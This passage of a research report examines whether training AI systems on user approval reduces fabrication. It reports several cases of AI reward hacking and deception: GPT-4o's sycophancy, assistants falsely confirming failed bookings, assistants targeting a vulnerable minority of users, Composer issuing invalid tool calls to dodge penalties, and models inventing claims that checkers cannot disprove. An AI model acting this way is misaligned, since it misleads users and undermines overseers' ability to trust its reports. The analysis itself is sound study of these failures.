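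The developer should then repeat the training with ordinary users' ratings of medical and historical answers included, since a deployed assistant would receive those too. If the advantage remains, a reward model can learn about fabrications that users miss from those they notice, under realistic conditions. If it disappears, approval from users who could not check the answers has cancelled out what the model learned from code and links, and the developer could get better results by discarding the medical and historical ratings.

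## What happens when an assistant is trained on user approval

The fourth premise is that training an assistant on the reward model's scores makes it fabricate less, rather than fabricate in ways that users miss. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which fact-checkers measure how often an assistant fabricates before and after training on real thumbs ratings. The closest evidence comes from companies that trained on users' reactions for other purposes and from experiments with simulated users.

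### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company saw that the model was flattering users, endorsing their doubts and anger, and urging them towards impulsive decisions. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

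According to OpenAI, the update generally looked good in the company's own evaluations and in the usual A/B test, a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI launched the update because users liked it, and later described that decision as a mistake. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, citing The New York Times, adds that the winning version did well because people returned to ChatGPT more often. It also reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned against releasing it.

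OpenAI blames the sycophancy on a combination of changes in this update, including the new thumbs signal and changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Thumbs ratings were not entirely new to its training. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI lists them among the signals it uses to shape its models and says the update focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither statement compares the update with a version that lacked the new thumbs signal, so the signal's share of the effect is unknown.

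Training changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a pleasing one at 0.5, while user approval scores the honest answer at 0.5 and the pleasing one at 0.8. If one change gives user approval 30% of the weight, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.71 to 0.59. If a second change raises that weight to 60%, the pleasing answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.62. A team that tested each change separately would accept both, because either one alone leaves the honest answer ahead.

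Sycophancy is a different fault from fabrication, and OpenAI did not report whether the updated model fabricated more often. But the failed A/B test matters for both, because a model trained partly on approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval. A developer who wants to know whether training has reduced fabrication therefore needs a test that does not depend on users' opinions.

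### Meta's Love reactions

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of user approval much more cleanly. It compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight approval received in training.

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so the team raised the share of loved messages to 10% in a set of one million examples and trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a Love. The team preferred Loves to thumbs-ups partly because Loves were more strongly correlated with users staying active. When a new user's share of Loves on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups.

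During training, the chatbot wrote four candidate answers to each prompt, and the team trained it on the one with the highest score. In every version, the score gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 to a separate safety reward model, while the Love model's weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

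| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Score from the helpfulness model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain is uncertain because its 95% interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%. The larger gain and the loss of helpfulness that came with it are both clear.

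In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a Love. This is the ending bias that Nie and colleagues found in Meta's social chatbot, and here it led the version with the highest Love weight to say goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

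The paper's appendix reports that users gave Loves to factual answers they took to be correct, but the reward model seemed "poor at discriminating factual vs. non-factual responses". Even so, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions. A reward model can therefore predict approval very well while containing very little information about truth. Han and colleagues concluded that theirs was probably useful only for tone and style, and advised developers to combine it with separate checks, including one for factual accuracy.

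They did not report how often each version made false statements. A reward model also trained on thumbs-downs might learn more about errors than this one did.

### An early warning from simulated users

Before either of these cases became public, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training on thumbs ratings might do. In each round, an assistant built on the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to users played by language models. The team labelled conversations with especially good or bad ratings as thumbs-ups or thumbs-downs, trained the assistant on them with KTO, and repeated the process with the new version.

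One of their four settings closely resembles the tenant's case. A user asks the assistant to book a flight, the booking software returns an error, and the user sees only what the assistant writes. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings to replies that mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the assistant often said that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as though it had never tried to book. The false confirmation is a confident fabrication, and the user will learn the truth only after rating it. However, the assistant had received the error message, whereas many fabrications occur because the model lacks the information.

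In the booking setting, no user could see the error. The team also studied a setting in which only some users were open to manipulation. Simulated users described harmful urges, such as wanting to return to drugs, and a minority gave good ratings to replies that encouraged those urges. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else sound advice. A developer looking at averages could easily miss this, because harming every one of those users would raise the overall rate of harmful answers by only two percentage points. The assistant also showed no difference from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

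Safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the assistant from lying about success in the booking setting. But the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, and the filter rarely caught this.

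These experiments show that a model can learn a dishonest strategy if users reward it. They don't show how often real users reward dishonesty, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to do so. Later evidence from real users supports part of the warning. GPT-4o became more agreeable after an update in which OpenAI gave user feedback more influence, Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often, and Claude users gave a higher share of thumbs-ups to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. None of these cases tests the most worrying result, that a model can learn to single out a small group of users.

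### Fabrication before and after training

Later experiments measured false claims directly, again using simulated approval instead of thumbs ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effect, in an experiment set in an imaginary shop. A customer who can see only prices asks for a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see a table of features, in which the cheapest product is listed as having the feature, is listed as lacking it, or has no entry for it. The paper compares Llama-3-8B before and after training that rewarded customers' satisfaction at the end of the conversation.

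| What the table showed | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after | Expressed uncertainty, before | Expressed uncertainty, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

When the table had no entry, the original model usually responded that it did not know. After training, it usually fabricated a confident claim that the product had the feature. Each condition had the same number of scenarios, so before training the table supported 73% of the model's claims that a feature was present, and after training it supported 39%.

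Liang and colleagues also estimated the probability that the model internally assigned to each feature being present. They found that training had mainly weakened the link between that probability and what the model claimed, rather than just making the model worse at reading the table. This suggests that some fabrications produced by approval training might be corrected without teaching the model new facts. The scenarios exaggerate the everyday risk, though, because the team always chose the cheapest product to make an honest answer as disappointing as possible.

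El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found much smaller effects. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two messages, and the researchers trained each model to imitate the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then compared the messages with the product description, biography or news article each was based on.

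| Share of messages with false or misleading claims | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches, Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Election messages, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Election messages, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts, Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

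The rate rose in five of the six cases, even though the instructions told the models to be truthful. One post inflated the number of deaths in a news story. But most messages remained accurate, and Llama's posts became more accurate while winning more approval. One possible reason for the difference from the shop experiment is that these models could please their audience without making false claims. A sales pitch can win with livelier writing, but a customer who wants 8K resolution will be pleased only by a claim that the television has it. The tenant's question is more like the customer's, because better writing will do little to satisfy a tenant who needs a precedent.

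Real people shared some of the simulated audience's preferences. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's 56% of the time.

Ratings given later might avoid the problem. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the same kind of shop by changing when simulated customers rated the assistant. When they rated it straight after the conversation, training steadily raised their satisfaction while the real value of their purchases fell, until on average they would have been better off buying nothing. When they rated it after learning how the purchase had turned out, satisfaction and value both rose. In an online study, real participants also made better choices with the assistant trained on later ratings, and were more satisfied.

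The assistant trained on immediate judgements did worse than the original model on general tests of truthfulness and hallucination, although its training covered only conversations about products. The one trained on later judgements did better. In the first assistant, dishonesty spread beyond the topic of its training, which is the opposite of the hope that thumbs-downs on noticed fabrications will teach an assistant to be honest about everything.

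A developer could imitate the remedy by asking the tenant a week later, when an adviser might have looked up the ruling, whether it had helped. The same question would not help with the vitamin claim, because the patient can never check it. In the simulation, customers always received some information about the outcome, and the developer had supplied the correct facts about every product.

OpenAI has moved in this direction since the GPT-4o update. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company changed how it uses feedback and is working on measures of long-term usefulness, but does not explain what changed. One measure it mentions is whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. This is a poor test for fabrications, because a tenant who still believes the 2014 ruling is real has good reason to return.

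Users can also introduce false facts deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that feedback from an ordinary account can make a small model favour a false claim. The effect was strong in multiple-choice tests but weak when the model answered questions about invented facts in its own words. If feedback can change which facts a model states, and not mainly its style as some researchers had assumed, accurate feedback could in principle correct a false claim.

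### Restraint learned from rejected code

The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from Cursor, a code editor whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next action and suggests it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trained the model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the new version to September 2025.

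In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so training teaches the model to make no suggestion when it is less sure than that. The real formula also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

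The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for the same amount of use. If the old acceptance rate had been 25%, for example, programmers would have accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions and rejected 750. The new model would make 790 suggestions instead, of which they would accept about 253 and reject 537. It learned to withhold mostly suggestions that programmers did not want. Developers would like an assistant to do the same with rulings it cannot support.

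Cursor's Tab has three advantages that thumbs ratings lack. Nearly every suggestion gets a response, because typing something else counts as rejecting it. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor can release a new version and collect data for the next training step within two hours.

The programmer is also a better judge than the tenant, because someone in the middle of writing a line usually knows what should come next and can compare the suggestion with it immediately. But accepted code may still not work. GitHub's *The road to better completions* warns that training for a high acceptance rate can favour many short, simple suggestions, so GitHub also measures how much accepted code programmers keep. An assistant trained to avoid thumbs-downs might similarly learn to give answers too vague to be wrong.

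Cursor itself set the reward for making no suggestion. In a chat, users rate the reply "I found no ruling on this point", and may well dislike it. A developer could copy Cursor by fixing the reward for such a reply at 0, whatever its rating, and rewarding other replies with 1 − *t* for approval and −*t* for disapproval. Answering would then have a higher expected reward than admitting it found nothing only if the chance of approval was above *t*.

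This can prevent a fabrication only if some users notice it. In the earlier example where 10% of users noticed that a ruling was invented, that ruling had 72% approval and a real one had 80%. A threshold of 75% would make the assistant withhold the invented ruling but still cite the real one. If nobody notices, both rulings have 80% approval, so no threshold can separate them.

### When training changes what gets rated

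Cursor later found that a model can also learn to avoid feedback. Composer, its agent for longer tasks, issues tool calls, which instruct other software to do things like read a file or run a command. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. A discarded example could not lower the model's reward, so training made Composer more likely to issue invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid calls as failures.

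Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Programmers sometimes need such questions, but the reward did nothing to limit them, and Composer made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in a live product, because real users complain when their work does not get done. In one A/B test, training on real use reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by about 3% and slightly increased the share of edits that stayed in the code. But they add that the reward must capture what users want, which a thumbs-up for an invented ruling does not.

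Composer's broken calls also show a weakness in correcting for missing ratings. Inverse propensity weighting treats the chance of a rating as a property of users that the developer can estimate, but training can change it. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 4% of the fabrications they notice, most of which are supposedly famous rulings that they can quickly look up. The developer correctly gives each of those ratings a weight of 25. Training then makes the assistant switch to inventing unreported decisions of minor courts, which take a week to disprove, and only 0.1% of the users who eventually find out return to rate the answer. With the old weight, each fabrication that users notice counts on average as one-fortieth of a fabrication, so the developer's figures show a sharp fall in noticed fabrications even if there are as many as before.

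Cursor could repair its data because software can detect a broken tool call, whether or not the programmer objects. The developer would need a person to look up the minor court's decision.

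## Using flagged answers to find errors that others then check

A developer can also use a thumbs-down only to choose which answers to check, and let a reviewer decide whether each one is true. Users can then sometimes be wrong, as long as they flag fabrications often enough to make the checking worthwhile.

### OpenAI's tests on flagged conversations

OpenAI keeps a set of ChatGPT conversations in which users of its earlier models reported factual errors. It removes personal details and has each new model answer the same prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a language model with web access then checks the new answers for false claims. OpenAI runs the same check on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, which it calls high-stakes.

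OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (all 2026) give results for both sets. OpenAI announced a result for GPT-5.4 on flagged prompts only, and did the same in the GPT-5.5 system card.

| Model | Compared with | Flagged conversations | High-stakes prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, using the web | Earlier models | 22.5% fewer hallucinations | 26.8% fewer |
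| GPT-5.3 Instant, without the web | Earlier models | 9.6% fewer hallucinations | 19.7% fewer |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false, answers 18% less likely to contain an error | – |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct, answers with an error 3% less common | – |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims | 52.5% fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rate roughly 30% lower | Over 60% lower |
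| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rate roughly 60% lower | Roughly 60% lower |

These are all relative changes, so a 33% fall could mean that false claims went from 30% to 20% of the total or from 3% to 2%. OpenAI also warns that it picked hard cases, so the underlying rates do not describe everyday use. Outsiders can learn even less about the earliest of these tests because OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) has no section on hallucinations.

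The GPT-5.5 result shows why it matters whether a tester counts claims or answers. OpenAI's "23% more likely to be factually correct" probably means that the share of false claims fell by 23%, since a 23% increase in accuracy is impossible if more than 81% of claims were already right. But GPT-5.5 also made more claims per answer. Suppose an older model makes ten claims per answer and 5% of them are false. If errors are independent, 40% of its answers contain at least one. A newer model that cuts the false share by 23%, to 3.85%, but makes 13 claims per answer still has an error in 40% of its answers. One invented ruling can mislead the tenant even if every other claim is true. The 3% improvement in whole answers may also be noise, since an OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run.

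More recent system cards also measure whether the new model repeats the specific error the user reported. This requires more than a thumbs-down, because OpenAI has to know which claim the user objected to. OpenAI found that the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the reported ones significantly less often. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than that version of Sol and was also less likely to repeat reported ones, but it shows the size of both gains only in a chart.

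OpenAI published figures of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on its internal hallucination benchmark. These probably come from an unrelated test, because OpenAI lists them under alignment and their ratio matches its statement that Astra was three times less likely to misdescribe its own capabilities.

### What a test built from flags misses

A conversation enters the flagged set only if a user noticed something wrong. The grader then checks every claim in the new answer, so it can catch an invented detail that the user missed. But if patients never question invented vitamin studies, conversations about vitamins will rarely be in the set. A new model could invent half as many court rulings and twice as many vitamin studies, and the test would still show an improvement.

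Testing on prompts that an older model failed can also make a newer model look better than it is. Suppose two equally accurate models answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 100 wrong, including 50 that both get wrong. On a test of the 100 questions the older model missed, the newer model misses only 50, so it appears to have halved the error rate. A test of the 100 questions the newer model missed would make the older model look better by the same margin.

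How much this affects OpenAI's figures depends on which model produced the flagged answers, and OpenAI says only that the flags came from users of "prior models." If that model was GPT-5.3 Instant, comparing it with GPT-5.5 Instant is unfair. If it was older than both, the comparison is fairer, though GPT-5.3 Instant probably still shares more of its mistakes than GPT-5.5 Instant does.

Counting repeated errors is an especially lenient measure, because a model that stops citing the invented 2014 ruling and cites an invented 2016 one instead counts as having avoided the reported error. The July version of Sol repeated reported errors much less often, but its error rate was only slightly lower, so it may have replaced some old mistakes with new ones.

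The high-stakes prompts provide a partial check because OpenAI did not choose them from users' complaints. Wherever OpenAI reported both results, the improvement on high-stakes prompts was about as large as on flagged conversations, or larger. The choice of flagged conversations is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gains.

The same comparison provides no evidence that the flags caused the improvements. If OpenAI had improved its models mainly by correcting flagged errors, the largest gains would probably be on flagged conversations. Other plausible causes include model size and better searching. OpenAI reports that larger models tend to make fewer factual errors, and GPT-5.3 Instant improved more than twice as much on flagged conversations with web access as without it, which suggests that better searching contributed to the gains. To measure the effect of the flags, OpenAI would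 have to train two versions of a model, one with corrected flagged answers and one without, and compare them on conversations that neither had seen.

OpenAI also tests its models on ordinary ChatGPT traffic, with less favorable results. Tests on representative prompts suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4, although it did better on the flagged conversations. OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details made some answers look fabricated. Before launching the July version of Sol, it replayed real conversations with the model and seems again to have forecast more fabricated facts. It called the overall rate very low and warned that the model judging this category was less precise than the others.

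These results may be measurement errors, and the category is not the same as factual errors in general. But twice in a row, the flagged conversations and the ordinary ones seemed to show opposite results. A developer with only the flagged set would not have known there was anything to investigate.

### Checking thumbs-downs and checking at random

In the example with a million answers and 50,000 fabrications, users gave 2,190 thumbs-downs. A reviewer who checked them all would find 290 fabrications.

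| Answers checked | Number | Fabrications found | Share of checks that find one | Share of all fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer with a thumbs-down | 2,190 | 290 | 13% | 0.6% |
| Answers drawn at random | 2,000 | about 100 | 5% | 0.2% |

The reviewer finds more than twice as many fabrications per hour by checking answers with a thumbs-down. But those answers include only 290 of the 50,000 fabrications, and the reviewer cannot use them to estimate how many fabrications are in the other 997,810 answers.

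The developer can answer that question with the random draw, which serves as an audit sample. If the true rate is 5%, an estimate from 2,000 checks will fall within about one percentage point of it 95% of the time. The developer can repeat the audit with each new model to see whether fabrication has become rarer, whatever users think of the answers.

If each check takes 15 minutes, an audit of 2,000 answers takes 500 hours, or about twelve and a half working weeks for one person. The estimates also become much less precise when the developer divides the sample by subject. With 20 subjects and 100 answers each, the estimate for a subject with a 5% rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

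Flags are better than random sampling for finding rare errors. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a harmful kind of fabrication. A random sample of 2,000 answers has an 82% chance of containing none. A million answers would include 100 with this fabrication, and if users notice half of them and mark down 4% of those, the log will contain two thumbs-downs for a reviewer to find.

One confirmed fabrication can also help the developer find others. If the tenant's thumbs-down leads a reviewer to confirm that the 2014 ruling does not exist, the developer can search the log for every other answer that cites it, even if the tenants who received those answers all believed it. If each of the 290 confirmed fabrications appeared in 20 other answers, with no overlap, the developer would find 5,800 more and reach 12% of the total. This works for names, cases and quotations that the assistant invents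 repeatedly, but not for details that it makes up differently each time.

### Verification bias

A developer who checks mostly thumbs-downs can badly overestimate how well users catch fabrications. Medical researchers call this mistake *verification bias*. In medicine, it arises when doctors give a definitive examination mainly to patients whose quick test was positive, and researchers then judge the quick test by the examined patients alone. Begg and Greenes (1983) worked out a correction in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*.

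Suppose 1,000 patients take a quick test, which is positive for 60 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are healthy. Doctors examine all 150 patients with a positive result and one in ten of the other 850. They find 60 ill patients in the first group and 4 in the second, so the test appears to catch 60 of 64 cases, or 94%, when it actually catches 60%. Counting each examined patient with a negative result ten times corrects the estimate, because the 4 missed cases become 40, which gives 60 out of 100.

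A thumbs-down on an assistant's answer is like a positive test, and fact-checking is like the examination that follows. Suppose the developer checks all 2,190 answers that got a thumbs-down and a random 2,000 of the rest. Reviewers find 290 fabrications among the thumbs-downs and about 100 in the random sample. Each sampled answer represents about 499 answers, so those 100 fabrications represent nearly 50,000, and users marked down about 0.6% of all fabrications. Counting only the fabrications that reviewers found would put the figure at 74%, because most answers without a thumbs-down were never checked.

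This is inverse propensity weighting again, with two differences. The developer chose the answers by lottery and so knows every propensity exactly, and the reviewers recorded whether the answer was true (*Y*) instead of whether the user liked it (*S*). The medical correction fails if doctors choose whom to examine because of symptoms they never write down, as they did in the electrocardiogram study, but a lottery prevents unrecorded factors from influencing which answers are reviewed.

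A lottery cannot help with facts that reviewers cannot check, such as a clause in the tenant's lease. Reviewers would have to record those answers as unverifiable.

### Asking randomly chosen users

The assistant could pick one answer in fifty at random and ask the user to rate it, instead of waiting for volunteers. This solves the problem of missing ratings if most people reply. Most users of the genetics tool replied when it asked them after every analysis, and the ratings of random songs on LaunchCast showed how much such ratings can differ from voluntary ones. But the request interrupts people, who may resent or dismiss it if they are in the middle of other work.

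If all 20,000 users in the million-answer example replied, the developer would know the share of satisfied users to within one percentage point. But as with the weighted ratings, only 6% of the thumbs-downs would be for fabrications, so requesting ratings at random is worse than using voluntary ratings for deciding what to check.

The assistant might change that by asking a more specific question, such as whether anything in the answer had turned out to be false. People who reviewed their own conversations for *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* did flag hallucinations when asked to look for them. Some users would object to true statements, as doubtful participants did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, but when someone else decides what is true, a false alarm wastes only the time needed to check it.

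### Asking again days later

A later request helps with fabrications that users discover after closing the window. In the earlier example with code, citations and untested details, users noticed 135 of 1,000 fabrications at the time, including only 15 of the 300 in citations. If users had found half of the invented citations by a week later, the total noticed would have doubled to 270, but it would still have included none of the untested details.

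The best evidence for asking users for feedback later comes from the simulated shop in *RLHS*. Its customers always learned something about the outcome, but the tenant might not have looked up the ruling. The developer should therefore ask whether the user has checked the answer, and should not count "it helped, but I never checked" as evidence of whether the answer was true.

People are also less likely to reply to later requests, since they forget conversations or stop using the product. The developer has to keep each conversation long enough to connect the reply to it. By the time enough replies arrive, a newer model may have replaced the one that wrote the answers.

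### Marking the false sentence

Highlighting a sentence solves the credit problem, in which a thumbs-down on a 300-word answer doesn't show that only 12 of the words were invented. It also saves reviewers work, because if an answer makes ten checkable claims, they need to check only the one that was highlighted.

The evidence that this improves training is indirect, since Petrushkov and colleagues relied on simulated users, and the people who gave more specific feedback through FeedbackGPT were study participants. In ordinary use, fewer people will highlight a sentence than press a button, and people who believe a fabrication won't highlight it.

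Reviewers who check only the marked sentence introduce verification bias on a smaller scale. The tenant may mark the ruling and overlook an invented deadline in the next paragraph. If the developer then labels every unmarked sentence as true, the reward model will be trained to score the deadline as true. Reviewers can avoid this by also checking a few unmarked sentences at random.

### Automated fact-checking

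Users' failure to notice fabrications is the hardest problem to fix with ratings. Automated fact-checking avoids it by not relying on users. OpenAI's tests, for example, used a language model that searches the web as a grader. A developer can run such a grader on both flagged and unflagged answers.

Even a mediocre checker would find far more fabrications than thumbs ratings do. If it caught 80% of the 50,000 fabrications and wrongly flagged 5% of the 950,000 true answers, it would flag 87,500 answers, of which 40,000 (46%) would be fabrications. A reviewer who checked 2,190 of those answers would confirm about 1,000 fabrications, compared with 290 from the same number of thumbs-downs.

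The checker's verdicts can also replace users' approval as the reward in training. Wen and colleagues' results with models trained on true correctness suggest that this would help, but the checker's mistakes would carry over into the reward. In this example, training would penalize 47,500 true answers, probably including many on obscure subjects that the web covers poorly.

An assistant could also learn which fabrications the checker fails to disprove. For example, an unreported decision by a minor court leaves no trace online, so the checker cannot show that the assistant made one up. Treating every unconfirmed claim as unsupported would discourage such fabrications, but it would also discourage some true claims that are poorly documented.

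Checking answers costs more to run than thumbs ratings, which users provide for free. Each check needs another model and often several searches, so a developer might check only a sample of live answers and reserve full checking for training. People must also audit the checker, including the answers it passes. The hypothetical checker would pass 912,500 answers, of which 10,000, or about one in 90, would contain a fabrication. OpenAI's warning about its judge for fabricated facts suggests that this is a practical concern.

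### Scoring that rewards admitted doubt

The remedies so far are ways to find fabrications, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) addresses one reason models produce them. It argues that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who train and select models for high scores end up with models that guess.

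They propose announcing a confidence threshold, *t*, and scoring accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, an admission of ignorance earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An assistant that is 40% sure of a ruling would expect to gain 0.4 points by citing it under ordinary scoring, but to lose 1.4 points under this rule. Apart from scale, Cursor's reward for code suggestions follows the same formula with a threshold of 25%. The difference is that Cursor's *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts the suggestion, and here it is the chance that the answer is true.

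The method requires questions with known answers, so the developer has to pay for fact-checking or use a checker's verdicts. It also makes the assistant decline to answer more often, and a high threshold will suppress some correct answers. It works only if the model can predict its own errors to some extent, and the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured suggest it can.

Recent models show that an assistant can guess less often without answering fewer questions correctly. On its test of factual recall, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was four percentage points higher. If Sol had answered 50 of 100 questions correctly, it would have given wrong answers to about 46 of the other 50. Astra would have answered 54 correctly and given about 23 wrong answers. The comparison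 does not show how OpenAI achieved this, so it is not evidence that a particular scoring rule produced the improvement.

Sol's 92% also shows another gap in the flagged conversations. Sol made slightly fewer errors in them than its predecessor did, even though it hardly ever admitted ignorance on the recall test.

Thumbs ratings can work against this remedy if the developer uses both. The scoring rule gives "I found no ruling on this point" 0 points and penalizes an invented ruling, but tenants may give the honest reply a thumbs-down and the invented ruling a thumbs-up. With a threshold of 50%, the invented ruling loses 1 point. If the developer also adds 2 points for a thumbs-up and subtracts 2 for a thumbs-down, the invented ruling ends up with 1 point and the honest reply with −2. To prevent this, the developer could ignore thumbs ratings when rewarding factual claims and admissions of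 doubt, and use them only to choose between answers that have passed the same check.
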